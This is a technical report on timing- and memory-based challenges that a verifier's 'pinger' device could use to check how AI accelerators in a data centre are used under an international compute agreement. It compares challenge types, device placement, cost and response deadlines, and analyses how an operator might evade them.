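*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, which Saleh Monfared and three colleagues published in February 2026, comes closer to the purpose of a pinger. It examines four kinds of challenge for settings where the verifier can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The researchers present the results as indicators of use, not an enforcement protocol. They leave the choice of thresholds to future work and have not measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss cheating.

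One kind of challenge is a proof of work, the type of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The GPU looks for an input that, together with the challenger's nonce, produces a hash below a set target. It can only do this by trying inputs until one works, and each attempt succeeds with the same small probability *p*. A GPU that makes *R* attempts per second therefore needs 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average, and twice as long if half of it is busy with other work. The hash function, Argon2id, is memory-hard and needs a megabyte of memory for each thread. The challenger sends a fresh nonce after every solution.

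Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles on a T4, a small Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2018. They timed 300 solutions with nothing else running, 300 alongside a language model that used about 2 GB of memory, and 300 alongside one that used about 9 GB. The smaller model delayed the solutions moderately, and the larger one delayed them more.

The drawback is that solving a puzzle is a matter of luck. The standard deviation of the solution time equals its average, so a single slow answer means almost nothing. The challenger has to add up the times of *n* puzzles and accept the total *S* if

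*S* ≤ χ² / (2*λ*) + *n* *t*₀.

Here *λ* is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, and *t*₀ is the communication delay for each puzzle. The value of χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on *n* and on how often an honest GPU is allowed to fail the test. The researchers suggest using at least about 20 puzzles. If honest GPUs are allowed to fail 5% of the time, the time limit for 20 puzzles is 39% longer than the expected time. An operator that diverts 28% of the GPU to other work would then pass about half the time.

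A strict agreement would need far more puzzles. The challenger needs about 8,200 to distinguish a fully available GPU from one with 5% of its capacity diverted, with a 1% chance of error either way. At one second per puzzle, this takes more than two hours. SAGE's checksum always involves the same amount of work, so its running time varied by only 0.2%. The challenger would need about 300,000 puzzles to match that precision.

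The puzzles also run on the GPU's ordinary cores, whereas AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists an A100's ordinary cores at 19.5 trillion operations per second in a common 32-bit format and its tensor cores at 312 trillion in a 16-bit format. The language models in the T4 tests slowed the puzzles down, but an operator could try to write a program that competes less with the puzzles. A slow answer also doesn't reveal the cause of the delay, which might be a forbidden training run or permitted inference.

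### Sequential delay functions

A delay function takes much of the luck out of the timing. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. The result is

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*.

The squarings in a chain have to happen in order, so the challenger occupies a whole GPU by having it compute many independent chains at once.

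*N* is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can reach *y* by a much shorter calculation. A pinger that stored the primes could therefore check an answer quickly by itself, though the operator could take the same shortcut if it ever learned them. Monfared and colleagues use a method in which nobody needs to know the primes after setup. The GPU also returns a proof, π, and the challenger checks that

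π^*q* × *g*^*r* = *y* mod *N*,

where *q* is a prime number derived from a hash of the inputs and *r* is the remainder of 2^*T* divided by *q*. This takes two short calculations regardless of the length of the chain. The challenger can also combine the proofs for many chains into one check.

The researchers again used a T4, this time with 256 chains. The times were much more consistent than those for the puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings. When each chain had about a million squarings, running a language model on the same GPU visibly changed the times. The effect depended on the model, because some models relied mainly on the ordinary cores and others on the tensor cores.

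Squaring, like the puzzles, is thus a poor test of the capacity that matters most for AI. It's also easier to outsource than the puzzles. The researchers rate the difficulty as medium for delay functions and high for parallel puzzles. A single CPU core may well square large numbers faster than a GPU core, so the GPU's advantage comes only from running many chains at once.

### Matrix multiplication

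Matrix multiplication, which the tensor cores perform, accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. For this challenge, the GPU expands a nonce into two matrices of random-looking numbers, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is below a target, the GPU has solved the challenge. Otherwise it derives two new matrices and tries again.

Monfared and colleagues tested this challenge on an H100 with matrices of 32,768 rows and columns. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models delayed them more. The researchers conclude that this challenge, unlike the hash puzzles and the chains of squarings, measures competition for the tensor cores. In comparing the four challenges, they rate the difficulty of outsourcing this one as only medium, although they also write that CPUs and remote clusters can't efficiently match the speed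 of tensor cores.

The target makes the running time depend on luck again. A pinger could drop the target and ask for a fixed number of multiplications, which would probably take about the same time on every run, as SAGE's checksum does.

The challenger can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a product *C* of matrices *A* and *B* without repeating the multiplication. In each round, the challenger picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most one half, so its chance of passing all five rounds used in these tests is at most 1 in 32. Five rounds take about 32 billion operations, some 2,200 times fewer than the roughly 70 trillion needed to multiply the matrices.

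This is still a lot for a small device, and the device also needs the product. With 32-bit numbers, the product is 4.3 GB, which would take 43 seconds to send at 0.1 GB per second. A pinger could avoid this transfer by combining the challenge with a commitment. The accelerator would return only the top hash of a Merkle tree over the product before the deadline, and the pinger would then request randomly chosen entries. If the pinger can generate any part of *A* and *B* from the nonce, recalculating one entry takes 32,768 multiplications. By the sampling formula for memory challenges, checking 459 entries would have a 99% chance of exposing an operator that got 1% of the product wrong, and would take about 15 million multiplications. But the hashing would add to the accelerator's work, and nobody appears to have tested such a scheme for a pinger.

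Rounding can also make an honestly computed product fail an exact comparison, because the rounding error in floating-point arithmetic depends on the order of the additions. Monfared and colleagues suggest either allowing a small error or using exact modular arithmetic. Allowing an error might let the operator use a less precise but faster number format. On an A100, tensor cores process 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point numbers. A challenge that used 8-bit integers would avoid both problems on this chip, because integer arithmetic is exact and Kimpson and colleagues list no faster format.

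### Testing whether data sits in on-board memory

Monfared and colleagues' other challenge tests where data is stored and is closely related to the filler challenges for memory. They put 60 GB of random data in an H100's HBM. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart, the challenger sends nonces, and the GPU has to compute Argon2id hashes that depend on the nonces and the stored data. If the data has been moved to host memory, it has to cross the much slower PCIe connection, and the answer arrives late.

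Across 550 measurements, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in HBM. The difference was still clear when the challenge came from another machine. The researchers also ran language models alongside the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't fit in the remaining HBM and pushed part of the random data into host memory, which visibly delayed the answers.

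A difference of 350 milliseconds is easy to detect, but that is the delay for moving all 60 GB. The researchers estimate the delay as the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. If that holds for smaller amounts, moving 1 GB would add only about 6 milliseconds. The tests compared HBM with host memory, but data in a neighbouring accelerator's HBM could arrive faster over NVLink.

This challenge also reveals little about computing capacity. An accelerator could keep the random data in place and use all its processors for other work between tests, as long as that work fit in the remaining 20 GB or so.

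### Which challenge suits a pinger

The four challenges differ in how easily a small device can check the answer, how much ordinary work they interrupt, and how much the results depend on the chip model.

| Challenge | Checking the answer | Effect on ordinary work | Dependence on chip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel puzzles | One hash, using about a megabyte of memory | Long series of tests, noticeably slower AI work | Expected speed differs for every model |
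| Delay functions | Two short calculations, or one if the device stores the primes | Noticeably slower AI work | Depends on clock speed and number of ordinary cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Billions of operations and gigabytes of data, or far less with sampling | Occupies the tensor cores that AI work needs | Depends on tensor cores, number format and rounding |
| Data in on-board memory | Needs the 60 GB of data, or answers prepared in advance | Little delay, but takes up most of the HBM | Depends on the speeds of HBM and PCIe |

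The entries on ordinary work come mainly from tests in which a language model ran for ten minutes alongside each challenge. The puzzles, delay functions and matrix multiplications ran continuously, used considerable power and memory, and competed with the model for the processors. The memory challenge ran only occasionally and had a negligible effect on power use and on how fast the model produced text. Part of this difference is due to the schedule, since a single surprise matrix multiplication would interrupt the model only briefly.

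Every challenge needs separate measurements for each type of accelerator, but SAGE depends most on the chip model because its code relies on the A100's exact number of registers, cache size and instruction timing. Ivanov and colleagues expect that small changes would be enough to support Nvidia's two previous GPU generations, and say that a manufacturer would be better placed to write such code. A matrix challenge is easier to adapt because manufacturers already supply fast multiplication software for their chips, but the verifier would have to make sure that the operator can't write much faster software.

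Monfared and colleagues propose turning the small rounding differences between chip models into a fingerprint and mixing it into the memory challenge, so that a different type of GPU would give a wrong or late answer. The fingerprint can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. The researchers find this acceptable for their purposes, but it would be a serious gap for a pinger, because a data centre may have thousands of identical accelerators, and one could help compute another's answer.

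For finding out whether an accelerator is free for AI work, a fixed amount of exact matrix multiplication seems the best choice. It uses the part of the chip that AI work uses, should have a steady running time and is hard to hand over to a CPU. The main things left to test are the sampling scheme and how completely the multiplication fills the chip, since standard multiplication software is designed only for speed, whereas SAGE deliberately occupies every register.

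Any of these challenges may also reveal information to the verifier that the operator wants to keep private. In the experiments, for example, response times varied with the size of the language model on the GPU. Monfared and colleagues suggest hiding this with random delays, but the delays would increase jitter and make cheating harder to detect.

### Why a pass covers only the moment of the test

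An operator can run a forbidden job until a challenge arrives, pause it, answer on time and then continue. It has to clear the processors quickly. An A100's registers hold about 28 megabytes in total, and its HBM can take in about 1.5 terabytes per second, so saving their contents would take roughly 20 microseconds. Stopping a job involves other steps too, but SAGE's limit allowed 2.3 milliseconds. A correct answer therefore shows only that the operator could make the whole chip available, and the chip may have been in use beforehand. If filler data occupied the rest of the memory during the challenge, the operator would have nowhere to put the paused job.

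A related problem is that an accelerator can run different software once a test ends. Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. SAGE closes the gap by having the checksum program start the user's program, so an attacker can't take over in between. A pinger can't do this, because the accelerator goes back to running the operator's software as soon as it has answered. If a half-second test runs once a minute, the operator can use the accelerator freely for the other 59.5 seconds.

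Back-to-back challenges would leave no gaps for other work, including permitted work, so the verifier could instead require challenges to take up a fixed share of the chip's capacity, such as half. A correct answer then proves only that the accelerator did at least the required work. To work out how much else it could have done, the verifier has to know the chip's total capacity and subtract the required work. If the challenge runs only on the ordinary cores, it leaves out the tensor cores, which are far more powerful.

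Kimpson and colleagues note that challenges like those of Monfared and colleagues run on the operator's own untrusted hardware, and they examine power measurement as an alternative. A power meter on the supply cable would keep recording between tests, and the operator could not falsify its readings through software. But the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On A100s, they found that they could not use the meter alone to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier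 rerun the declared work.

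## Choosing where the device sits

Everything between a pinger and the memory it tests adds delay. A constant delay does little harm, because it affects every answer equally and the verifier can subtract it. Parts whose delay varies, such as network cards, switches and the operator's software, cause more trouble. A closer pinger has fewer of these parts between it and the memory, so it can detect smaller differences in response time. But closer positions need more devices, in places that are harder to reach.

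### Response-time domains

Suppose that answers from two places in memory take *t*₁ and *t*₂ on average, and that *r* is the smallest difference the pinger can reliably detect from its position. By Cankaya's definition, the two places belong to the same response-time domain if

|*t*₁ − *t*₂| < *r*.

If fetching data from a neighbouring server adds one microsecond, a pinger that can detect a difference of a tenth of a microsecond can tell the two servers apart. If the pinger sits behind several busy switches, the smallest difference it can detect might be five microseconds. It then can't distinguish the two servers, so they belong to one domain, probably along with many others.

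The size of the domain limits what the pinger can prove. When the pinger requests data, a correct answer that arrives on time shows that the data is somewhere in the domain, but not where. To show that no memory is free, the verifier has to fill the whole domain, including host memory and any disks fast enough to answer in time. Otherwise the operator could move some of the filler to unused memory elsewhere in the domain. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators has about 1.5 terabytes of HBM to fill, and a group of 72 has about 13.8 terabytes. The pinger can test the accelerators one after another, but all the filler has to stay in place until it has finished, so permitted work stops throughout the domain. With smaller domains, the verifier could test one server while the others keep working.

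The verifier can also shrink a domain by having someone unplug cables. Cankaya notes that a test for free memory must rule out RDMA, either through response times or physical disconnection. If a server's only remaining network cable leads to the pinger, the operator can't fetch data from other machines, and the pinger no longer has to detect the microsecond or so that this would take.

A well-chosen question can make up for some distance. Suppose it requires *n* reads in a row, each at a place that depends on the result of the previous one. If the operator has moved a fraction *f* of the data to a place where each read takes *d* longer, the answer is late by about

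*n* × *f* × *d*.

If a question requires 10,000 reads, 1% of the data has been moved, and each read of moved data takes an extra microsecond, the total delay is about 100 microseconds. The network adds its jitter only once per exchange, so a pinger several switches away might still detect the delay. The method fails if another machine holds a complete copy of the data, because the operator can then forward the whole question to that machine, which adds a single round trip however many reads the question requires.

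Placing the pinger closer to the accelerator does not help it much in telling HBM from host memory. For a single small read from a PCIe slot or the network, host memory is usually no further away than HBM, and may be nearer. To tell them apart, the pinger needs a challenge that makes the accelerator itself process a lot of data. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, such a challenge produced the 350-millisecond difference for 60 GB, which was clear even from another machine.

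### Evidence from phones

The best-documented arguments for placing the device close to the hardware it tests come from phone security. *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms* (Jakobsson and Johansson, 2010) presented memory-printing, a test for malware running on a phone. Such malware needs some of the phone's RAM. The test uses all the RAM that should be free, so malware that stays there makes the phone respond late or incorrectly.

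1. The phone moves the contents of its RAM to flash, a slower memory that keeps data without power.
2. The verifier sends a random seed, and the phone expands it into pseudorandom data that fills the free RAM.
3. The verifier sends another seed. The phone goes through the RAM in a scattered order and changes each piece using a value that depends on the previous steps. Along the way it reports intermediate results and receives new seeds.
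4. The verifier sends a key, and the phone uses it to compute a hash of its entire memory.
5. If all the results are correct and on time, the phone carries out a sensitive task, such as opening a secure connection, and then restores the RAM.

The scattered order slows RAM access only a little but slows flash access a lot, because flash handles data in large blocks. The new seeds make it hard for malware to get help from an outside computer, because sending each seed out and getting the result back takes time.

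On the Android G1, an early smartphone, reading or writing four bytes in RAM took 20 nanoseconds. Jakobsson and Johansson estimated that flash would take at least about one microsecond to read and two to write, plus two milliseconds if the phone had to erase a block first. A flash read was thus only about a microsecond slower than a RAM read. Sending a message one way took 7 milliseconds over local WiFi and 80 milliseconds over 3G. If that delay varied by one millisecond, the variation could mask the extra time taken by about a thousand flash reads.

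A base station could do the timing, but using the SIM card instead could reduce this variation. The card is inside the phone but runs separately from the phone's own software. It decrypts each seed, passes it to the phone and counts upwards in a loop until the phone replies. At the end it sends the counts and results to the verifier. Standard Java Cards, a common type of smart card, can't keep counting while they wait for the phone, so the method needs a modified card. A longer report, *Assured Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms* (2010), describes how a SIM card can remove almost all of the variation.

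Jakobsson and Johansson built a close variant of memory-printing on a circuit board with 256 MB of RAM, and estimated that a run would take about a minute on a typical phone. However, they based their argument for the SIM card on typical network delays, and the 2010 paper doesn't report an experiment comparing a SIM card with a more distant timer.

Later designs kept the timer on the phone. LightSec, a 2011 design that Cankaya lists alongside memory-printing, also distinguishes RAM from flash and uses a SIM card. The serial link between card and phone is slow, but Cankaya points out that its low jitter is what matters. Jakobsson and Stewart, in *Mobile Malware*, advise placing the verifier close to the phone because steady delays make the test more efficient. They suggest timing the test in the SIM card or in the modem processor, which handles the phone's radio connection. Their test fills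 only the processor's cache and takes less than 1.5 milliseconds on a typical 2013 smartphone. In the 2010 figures, a single WiFi message took several times as long.

Researchers have used the same principle outside phones. In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), a smart card measures how long a computer's TPM, a security chip, takes to respond to challenges. A late response may mean that a different machine is responding over a fast data link. The paper's experiments suggested that timing could reveal this at practical link speeds. MULTIPASS, the checksum for chips with small memories, connects the timer to the chip with a dedicated cable. According to Cankaya, jitter on this cable must be under a microsecond.

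These precedents assume a weaker opponent: malware on a phone, which is only software. A data centre operator can open its own servers, so any pinger inside them needs physical protection. The timing differences are also much smaller in a data centre. By the 2010 figures, a phone needed at least 14 milliseconds to send a wireless message and get a reply. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds, roughly ten thousand times less. If network jitter was a problem for phones, it's likely to be a bigger one for a pinger that has to tell two servers apart.

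### From a PCIe slot to the edge of the data centre

A **PCIe slot** inside the server is the closest an outside device could get to the accelerator without changes to the accelerator itself. SAGE's enclave timed the GPU from a similar distance, across one PCIe connection. The challenger in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* also runs on the host side. An operator could tamper with a program on its own CPU, so a pinger would move the timing to a separate card.

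A request from the card passes through the CPU or a PCIe switch, and then through the accelerator's circuits. Even when the data doesn't pass through the CPU, the operator's software there assigns the addresses that devices use to reach each other. That software might direct a request meant for HBM to host memory instead. The card should be better than any more distant device at distinguishing the server's memory from memory elsewhere. But it may be unable to distinguish accelerators that share an NVLink connection, since each can quickly read its neighbours' HBM.

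Installing the card is difficult because someone has to open every server and find a free slot and enough power and cooling for another device. The operator may also object because PCIe cards can often read a server's memory directly, including confidential model weights. Cankaya requires that the verification system add no significant risk of exposing the operator's data, a standard this card would have trouble meeting.

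The **server's network uplink** is the cable that connects the server to the data centre's ordinary network. A challenge sent from here passes through the network card and PCIe, and usually through network software on the CPU. Cankaya estimates that, for a probe at this position, a fetch from another server would take about ten times as long as the timing noise if the software bypasses the operating system's usual network handling. This estimate is for host memory. The margin could be smaller for HBM, which is at least one more step away.

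Accelerators usually exchange data with other servers over the backend, a separate and much faster network. A pinger on a server's ordinary uplink would not detect a fetch over the backend directly, but it might detect the resulting delay. Because the pinger's cable leads to only one server, a challenge has to pass through that server before any other machine can help answer it. A technician could also install the pinger without opening the server.

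The pinger loses this advantage at the **rack switch**, which connects several servers to the rest of the network. The operator controls the switch and could send the challenge to another server that holds the data. That server is just as close to the pinger and can answer just as quickly. All servers on the switch therefore form one domain, even if the pinger's clock is very precise. The verifier could avoid this by supplying the switch or running a separate cable to each server, but this would give up much of the saving in equipment. Other traffic may also delay a challenge in the switch and increase the jitter. The pinger is easy to install if the switch has a spare port.

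The next position is the **edge of a group of tightly linked accelerators**. In a common type of server, NVLink joins eight accelerators, so the server is the group and its edge is the uplink. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 accelerators in one rack of 18 trays, each with four accelerators and its own CPUs. Cankaya suggests one probe for each such group but doesn't specify how it would connect. The probe would probably have to use a network cable or a PCIe slot, since NVLink is Nvidia's own standard. If it connected to only one tray, that tray's CPUs would have to forward challenges to the other trays.

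Such a pinger would treat the whole group's HBM as one domain. This is coarse, but it may suit these machines because operators often split a large model across the accelerators in a group. The pinger could check that the model is somewhere in the group, or that the group has no room for another model.

If the pinger sits at the **edge of the data centre**, a challenge crosses every layer of the operator's network before it reaches a server. The pinger probably could not tell the servers apart, but it could still detect help from a distant site, because fetching data from 100 kilometres away adds about a millisecond of travel time through the fibre alone. To show that no memory is free, the verifier would have to fill the whole site's HBM, about 19 petabytes for 100,000 accelerators with 192 GB each, and all permitted work would have to stop at the same time.

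The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would be at this edge. Its taps make timing less important, because they would record any data the operator fetched from outside. The gateway also removes information hidden in the timing of messages, presumably by changing when they leave. A pinger outside the gateway would then measure the gateway's delays along with the server's, so the pinger should be on the inner side.

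### Counting devices for 100,000 accelerators

The table compares two versions of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. In one, each server holds eight accelerators and each rack holds four servers. In the other, each rack holds one group of 72 accelerators in trays of four. The table also includes an intermediate position for the device, at the edge of a larger unit called a pod. For data centres that only run finished models, Cankaya would place taps around pods of a few hundred accelerators, and the table uses 288.

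| Position | What the pinger might tell apart | Devices with servers of 8 | Devices with groups of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe slot | One server's memory from another's, unless NVLink connects them | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Server uplink | The same, with more jitter | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Rack switch | One rack from another | 3,125 | 1,389 |
| Edge of tightly linked group | The group from everything else | 12,500 | 1,389 |
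| Edge of pod | The pod from everything else | 348 | 348 |
| Edge of data centre | The site from distant sites | One per outside link | One per outside link |

The first two rows assume one device per server or tray. If every accelerator needed its own pinger, there would be 100,000. For groups of 72 accelerators, a device in every tray might add little, because NVLink lets the accelerators share data across trays. The verifier could install 25,000 devices and still be unable to distinguish the accelerators within each group.

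Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If each accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the server, the data centre's hardware costs $4 billion, and 1% of that is $40 million. Spending all of it on pingers would allow $3,200 per device with one for each server of eight accelerators, $28,800 with one for each group of 72, and about $115,000 with one for each pod. The real allowance would be smaller because the same budget must also pay for the taps and auditing rooms.

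Fitting probes to only a random sample of servers would save money, but the operator would know which servers have them. It could run only permitted work on those servers and hide its forbidden work on the rest. Random sampling works for memory locations because the operator can't predict which ones the pinger will check. To get the same effect with servers, the verifier would have to put identical boxes on all of them and keep secret which boxes contain a working pinger.

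### Modifying taps or adding probes

Cankaya calls turning existing taps into pingers a slight modification, and one probe per server an expensive system.

A modified tap could send the challenges itself. The simplest taps split the light in a fibre and only copy traffic, so the verifier would have to add a transmitter. Or the tap could sit between a separate pinger and the servers and hash the challenges and answers along with all other traffic. Both sides would then have a record of the challenges the pinger sent. The taps already need power, physical protection and a way to report to the verifier, so the extra installation work should be fairly small.

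Cankaya would put the taps on the ordinary network by default because the backend carries far more data and its traffic tolerates little delay. If the taps surround a pod, the accelerators inside can still exchange data over the backend without it passing through a tap. A pinger built into the taps could therefore at best show that the pod as a whole holds certain data or has no free memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar limit, in that taps can be retrofitted to existing accelerators but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

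One probe per tightly linked group is a compromise between these options. Cankaya expects it to cost far less than the monitored hardware. This seems plausible for a group of 72 accelerators, which would cost about $2.9 million at the assumed price. For servers of eight accelerators, it is the same as the one-probe-per-server system he calls expensive. Both claims can be true, since a probe can cost much less than a server but much more than a modified tap. But the case for one probe per group is much stronger for larger groups.

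For an agreement that limits free memory, the edge of a 72-accelerator group looks like the best position to test first. It needs relatively few devices, and the verifier can fill one group's memory at a time while the other groups keep working. Unplugging the group's other network cables during the test would also make up for poor timing. A verifier that needs to know which server holds the data will probably have to use the uplink, or a PCIe slot if the network card's jitter is higher than Cankaya estimates.

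## Setting the deadline for an answer

A deadline has to be longer than an honest answer usually takes and shorter than the quickest dishonest one. The right length depends on what the pinger requests. An honest server can return one small piece of data in a microsecond or two, and the pinger has to detect the extra delay if the server fetches the data from another machine. This is called a latency deadline. A digest of the whole memory takes tens of milliseconds or more, so a microsecond either way makes no difference. The deadline instead has to limit how much missing data the operator can bring in, so it is called a throughput deadline.

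### The time budget for one read

Suppose a cable connects the pinger to a server's network card, and the pinger requests 64 bytes of host memory. The request travels down the cable, the card reads the data from memory over PCIe, and the answer travels back. Two studies of ordinary servers measured most of these steps.

In *Breaking Band*, Zambre and Chandramowlishwaran (2020) connected two servers with InfiniBand, a type of fast network common in supercomputers, and used an instrument in front of one network card to record when each message crossed PCIe. In *Understanding PCIe performance for end host networking*, Neugebauer and colleagues (2018) programmed network cards to read small pieces of host memory and timed about two million reads per test.

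| Step | Time in nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Network cards and a short cable, both ways | 550 |
| Card reads host memory over PCIe | 547 |
| Data is not in the CPU's cache | 70 more |
| Memory belongs to the server's other CPU | 100 more |
| Server has to look up the memory address | 330 more |
| Each network switch, both ways | 216 more |
| Each extra metre of cable, both ways | 10 more |

The first two rows add up to about 1.1 microseconds. Uncached data and an address lookup bring the total to 1.5 microseconds. The figures come from different machines, all several years old, so the total is only a rough guide.

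The address lookup would do little harm because its delay would be almost constant. Devices use their own memory addresses, and a part of the server called the IOMMU translates them. It stores recent translations, but Neugebauer and colleagues worked out that it had room for only 64, each covering 4 kilobytes in their test. A pinger that asks for random places in hundreds of gigabytes would therefore need a new lookup nearly every time. Cable delay is also almost constant and does little harm, although a hundred metres of cable add a microsecond.

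Calculation is the last item in the time budget, and it can easily take longer than the rest. In the read-back scheme, the server hashes a 4-kilobyte block together with a nonce. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so this takes about 65 sequential steps. If an accelerator core needs a microsecond per step, the hash takes 65 microseconds. A CPU with built-in hashing instructions could probably do this in two or three microseconds. The operator could move the hashing to the CPU and use the 60 microseconds saved for dozens of remote fetches.

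A latency challenge should therefore involve as little calculation as possible. With 64-byte blocks, hashing takes only a step or two. The Merkle tree over 100 GB then has about 1.6 billion blocks instead of 24 million, but proving that a block belongs takes only six more neighbouring hashes (31 instead of 25). Filler isn't confidential, so the server can return it directly instead of hashing it.

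### What a fetch from another server adds

Cankaya estimates that a local read of host memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds and an RDMA read from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. For fast disks, he uses Intel's figures for its P5800X drive, which are 3 microseconds for small reads and under 6 on average. He expects jitter of tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds on a well-tuned server.

The local figure is the memory's own response time. The 547 nanoseconds that Neugebauer and colleagues measured also includes the time a network card needs to reach the memory across PCIe. This extra time matters little for the deadline, because every honest answer includes it.

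Cankaya's range for RDMA is consistent with the measured steps. To read data from another server, software passes a request to its network card. The request crosses the network, the second server's card reads that server's memory, and the data returns to the first server's memory. Using the numbers from the two studies, this takes about 1.85 microseconds, or 2.1 with a switch in between, both near the top of the range.

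However, a cheater might not need the whole round trip. The network cards that Neugebauer and colleagues used are commercial products with programmable processors. An operator might program such a card to recognise a challenge and pass it straight to a second server. The memory read on the second server would replace the local one, so only the trip between the two cards would add time, about 0.55 microseconds. If jitter is 100 nanoseconds, that delay is five or six times the noise, rather than ten or more. With honest answers at 1.5 microseconds and the fastest dishonest ones at 2.05, a deadline of 1.75 would leave a margin of about 0.3 microseconds on either side.

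Newer hardware may narrow this gap. Zambre and Chandramowlishwaran found that 72% of the time for a small message went to the processors and PCIe connections of the two servers, and the rest to the network. Manufacturers can shorten the time spent in the servers. On the successor to Japan's K supercomputer, Fujitsu put the network circuits on the processor chip, which cut the delay of an RDMA write by nearly 400 nanoseconds. The parties would have to revise a latency deadline whenever the operator installs a new generation of equipment.

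The operator and the verifier would also have to agree on who measures how long an honest answer takes. If the operator does, it can slow its server by a microsecond during the measurements and later use that microsecond for remote fetches. The verifier would do better to buy the same hardware, make it answer as fast as possible, and base the deadline on that time. The operator would then have to keep its servers equally well tuned or fail the test.

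### Jitter on two similar servers

Cankaya's estimate of jitter rests partly on one measurement by Neugebauer and colleagues. On a server with an Intel Xeon E5, a common data-centre processor at the time, 99.9% of reads took between 520 and 600 nanoseconds, and the slowest of two million took 947. If a pinger's measurements varied no more than this, it could easily detect a remote fetch.

The same test on a Xeon E3 of the same generation gave very different results.

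| Share of reads completed | Xeon E5 | Xeon E3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest read | 520 ns | 493 ns |
| 50% | 547 ns | 1,213 ns |
| 99% | under 600 ns | 5,707 ns |
| 99.9% | about 600 ns | 11,987 ns |
| Slowest read | 947 ns | 5.8 ms |

A deadline that 99.9% of honest reads on the Xeon E3 could meet would be about 12 microseconds, which is long enough to fetch the data from another server or a fast disk. Neugebauer and colleagues suspected that hidden power-saving modes caused the E3's long delays. Xeon E5 machines also had long delays, though of less than a millisecond, until the researchers turned power saving off. Turning it off on the E3 made little difference. They found no regular pattern in the long delays, so a pinger couldn't avoid them by choosing when to send challenges.

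Even the good result came from favourable conditions, because the card repeatedly read a small area of memory already in the CPU's cache. Neugebauer and colleagues had not yet studied servers with several fast PCIe devices, and an AI server typically has eight accelerators and several network cards. The figures also exclude any jitter from the network and from software that handles the challenge.

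The pinger's clock is unlikely to be the weak point. The two types of card in these tests could measure time in steps of 19 and 4 nanoseconds.

When engineers measure a network's delay, they often send the same message many times and keep the fastest result, which removes most of the jitter. A pinger can't do this by repeating a question, because once the operator has fetched the missing data for the first answer, it can keep the data at hand for the repeats. The verifier therefore has to use a new location in the data for every ping and accept the jitter in each measurement.

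### Reaching HBM

These figures are all for host memory. A network card can also read an accelerator's HBM directly, but if the request goes through the CPU chip, it crosses PCIe twice in each direction. At the 137 nanoseconds per crossing that Zambre and Chandramowlishwaran measured, the two extra crossings add about 275 nanoseconds. The accelerator's memory access adds a few hundred more. The whole read would therefore probably take around a microsecond, about twice as long as a read of host memory. Neither study measured this route, so its jitter is unknown.

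Alternatively, a program on the accelerator could read the data and calculate the answer. Starting a program on a GPU typically takes several microseconds, longer than a remote fetch. If the starting time varies by even one microsecond, the variation can hide the difference the pinger must detect. The operator could instead keep a small program running permanently to wait for challenges, though this would take some capacity from permitted work.

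The challenge should also reach the accelerator without passing through host memory. *GPU peer-to-peer techniques applied to a cluster interconnect* (2013) compared direct transfers between GPUs with transfers through host memory, and found that most of the extra delay came from the two copy commands that the indirect route required. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a design in which the network card writes the nonces directly into HBM. Its experiments recorded both the total time and the time spent on the GPU alone. A pinger could trust only the total time, because the operator's machine reports the GPU time.

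Timing also varies inside the accelerator. The time to read HBM depends on which multiprocessor reads which region, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses this pattern to characterise a GPU. Ivanov and colleagues measured read times of 250 to 500 clock cycles on an A100, or roughly 0.2 to 0.35 microseconds. This spread is larger than the jitter of the well-behaved Xeon. The verifier could remove part of it by fixing which multiprocessor answers and setting a separate deadline for each memory region.

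A latency deadline for HBM looks feasible if the network card reads the data directly, but its feasibility is less certain if the accelerator has to take part. Asking for a digest avoids most of this difficulty because computing one takes much longer than any of these delays.

### A deadline for reading the whole memory

Suppose an accelerator has a memory of size *M*, and a link can bring in data from elsewhere at speed *B*. Before a deadline *T*, the link can deliver at most *B* × *T*. The largest share of the memory that the operator can leave out and fetch during the test is therefore

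*B* × *T* / *M*.

An H100 takes about 32 milliseconds to read its 100 GB of memory at about 3,160 GB per second, according to the rounded figures used earlier for the memory exhaustion protocol. A disk link of 10 GB per second moves 0.32 GB in that time, or 0.3% of the memory.

If the deadline equals the time an honest accelerator needs to read its memory, the size of the memory cancels out and the share is the speed of the link divided by the speed of the memory. The table applies this to the nominal speeds of other links in an H100 server.

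| Where the missing data is | Link speed | Data fetched in 32 ms | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 10 GB/s | 0.3 GB | 0.3% |
| Another server, over a fast network card | 50 GB/s | 1.6 GB | 1.6% |
| Host memory, over PCIe | 64 GB/s | 2.0 GB | 2.0% |
| A neighbouring accelerator, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 14 GB | 14% |

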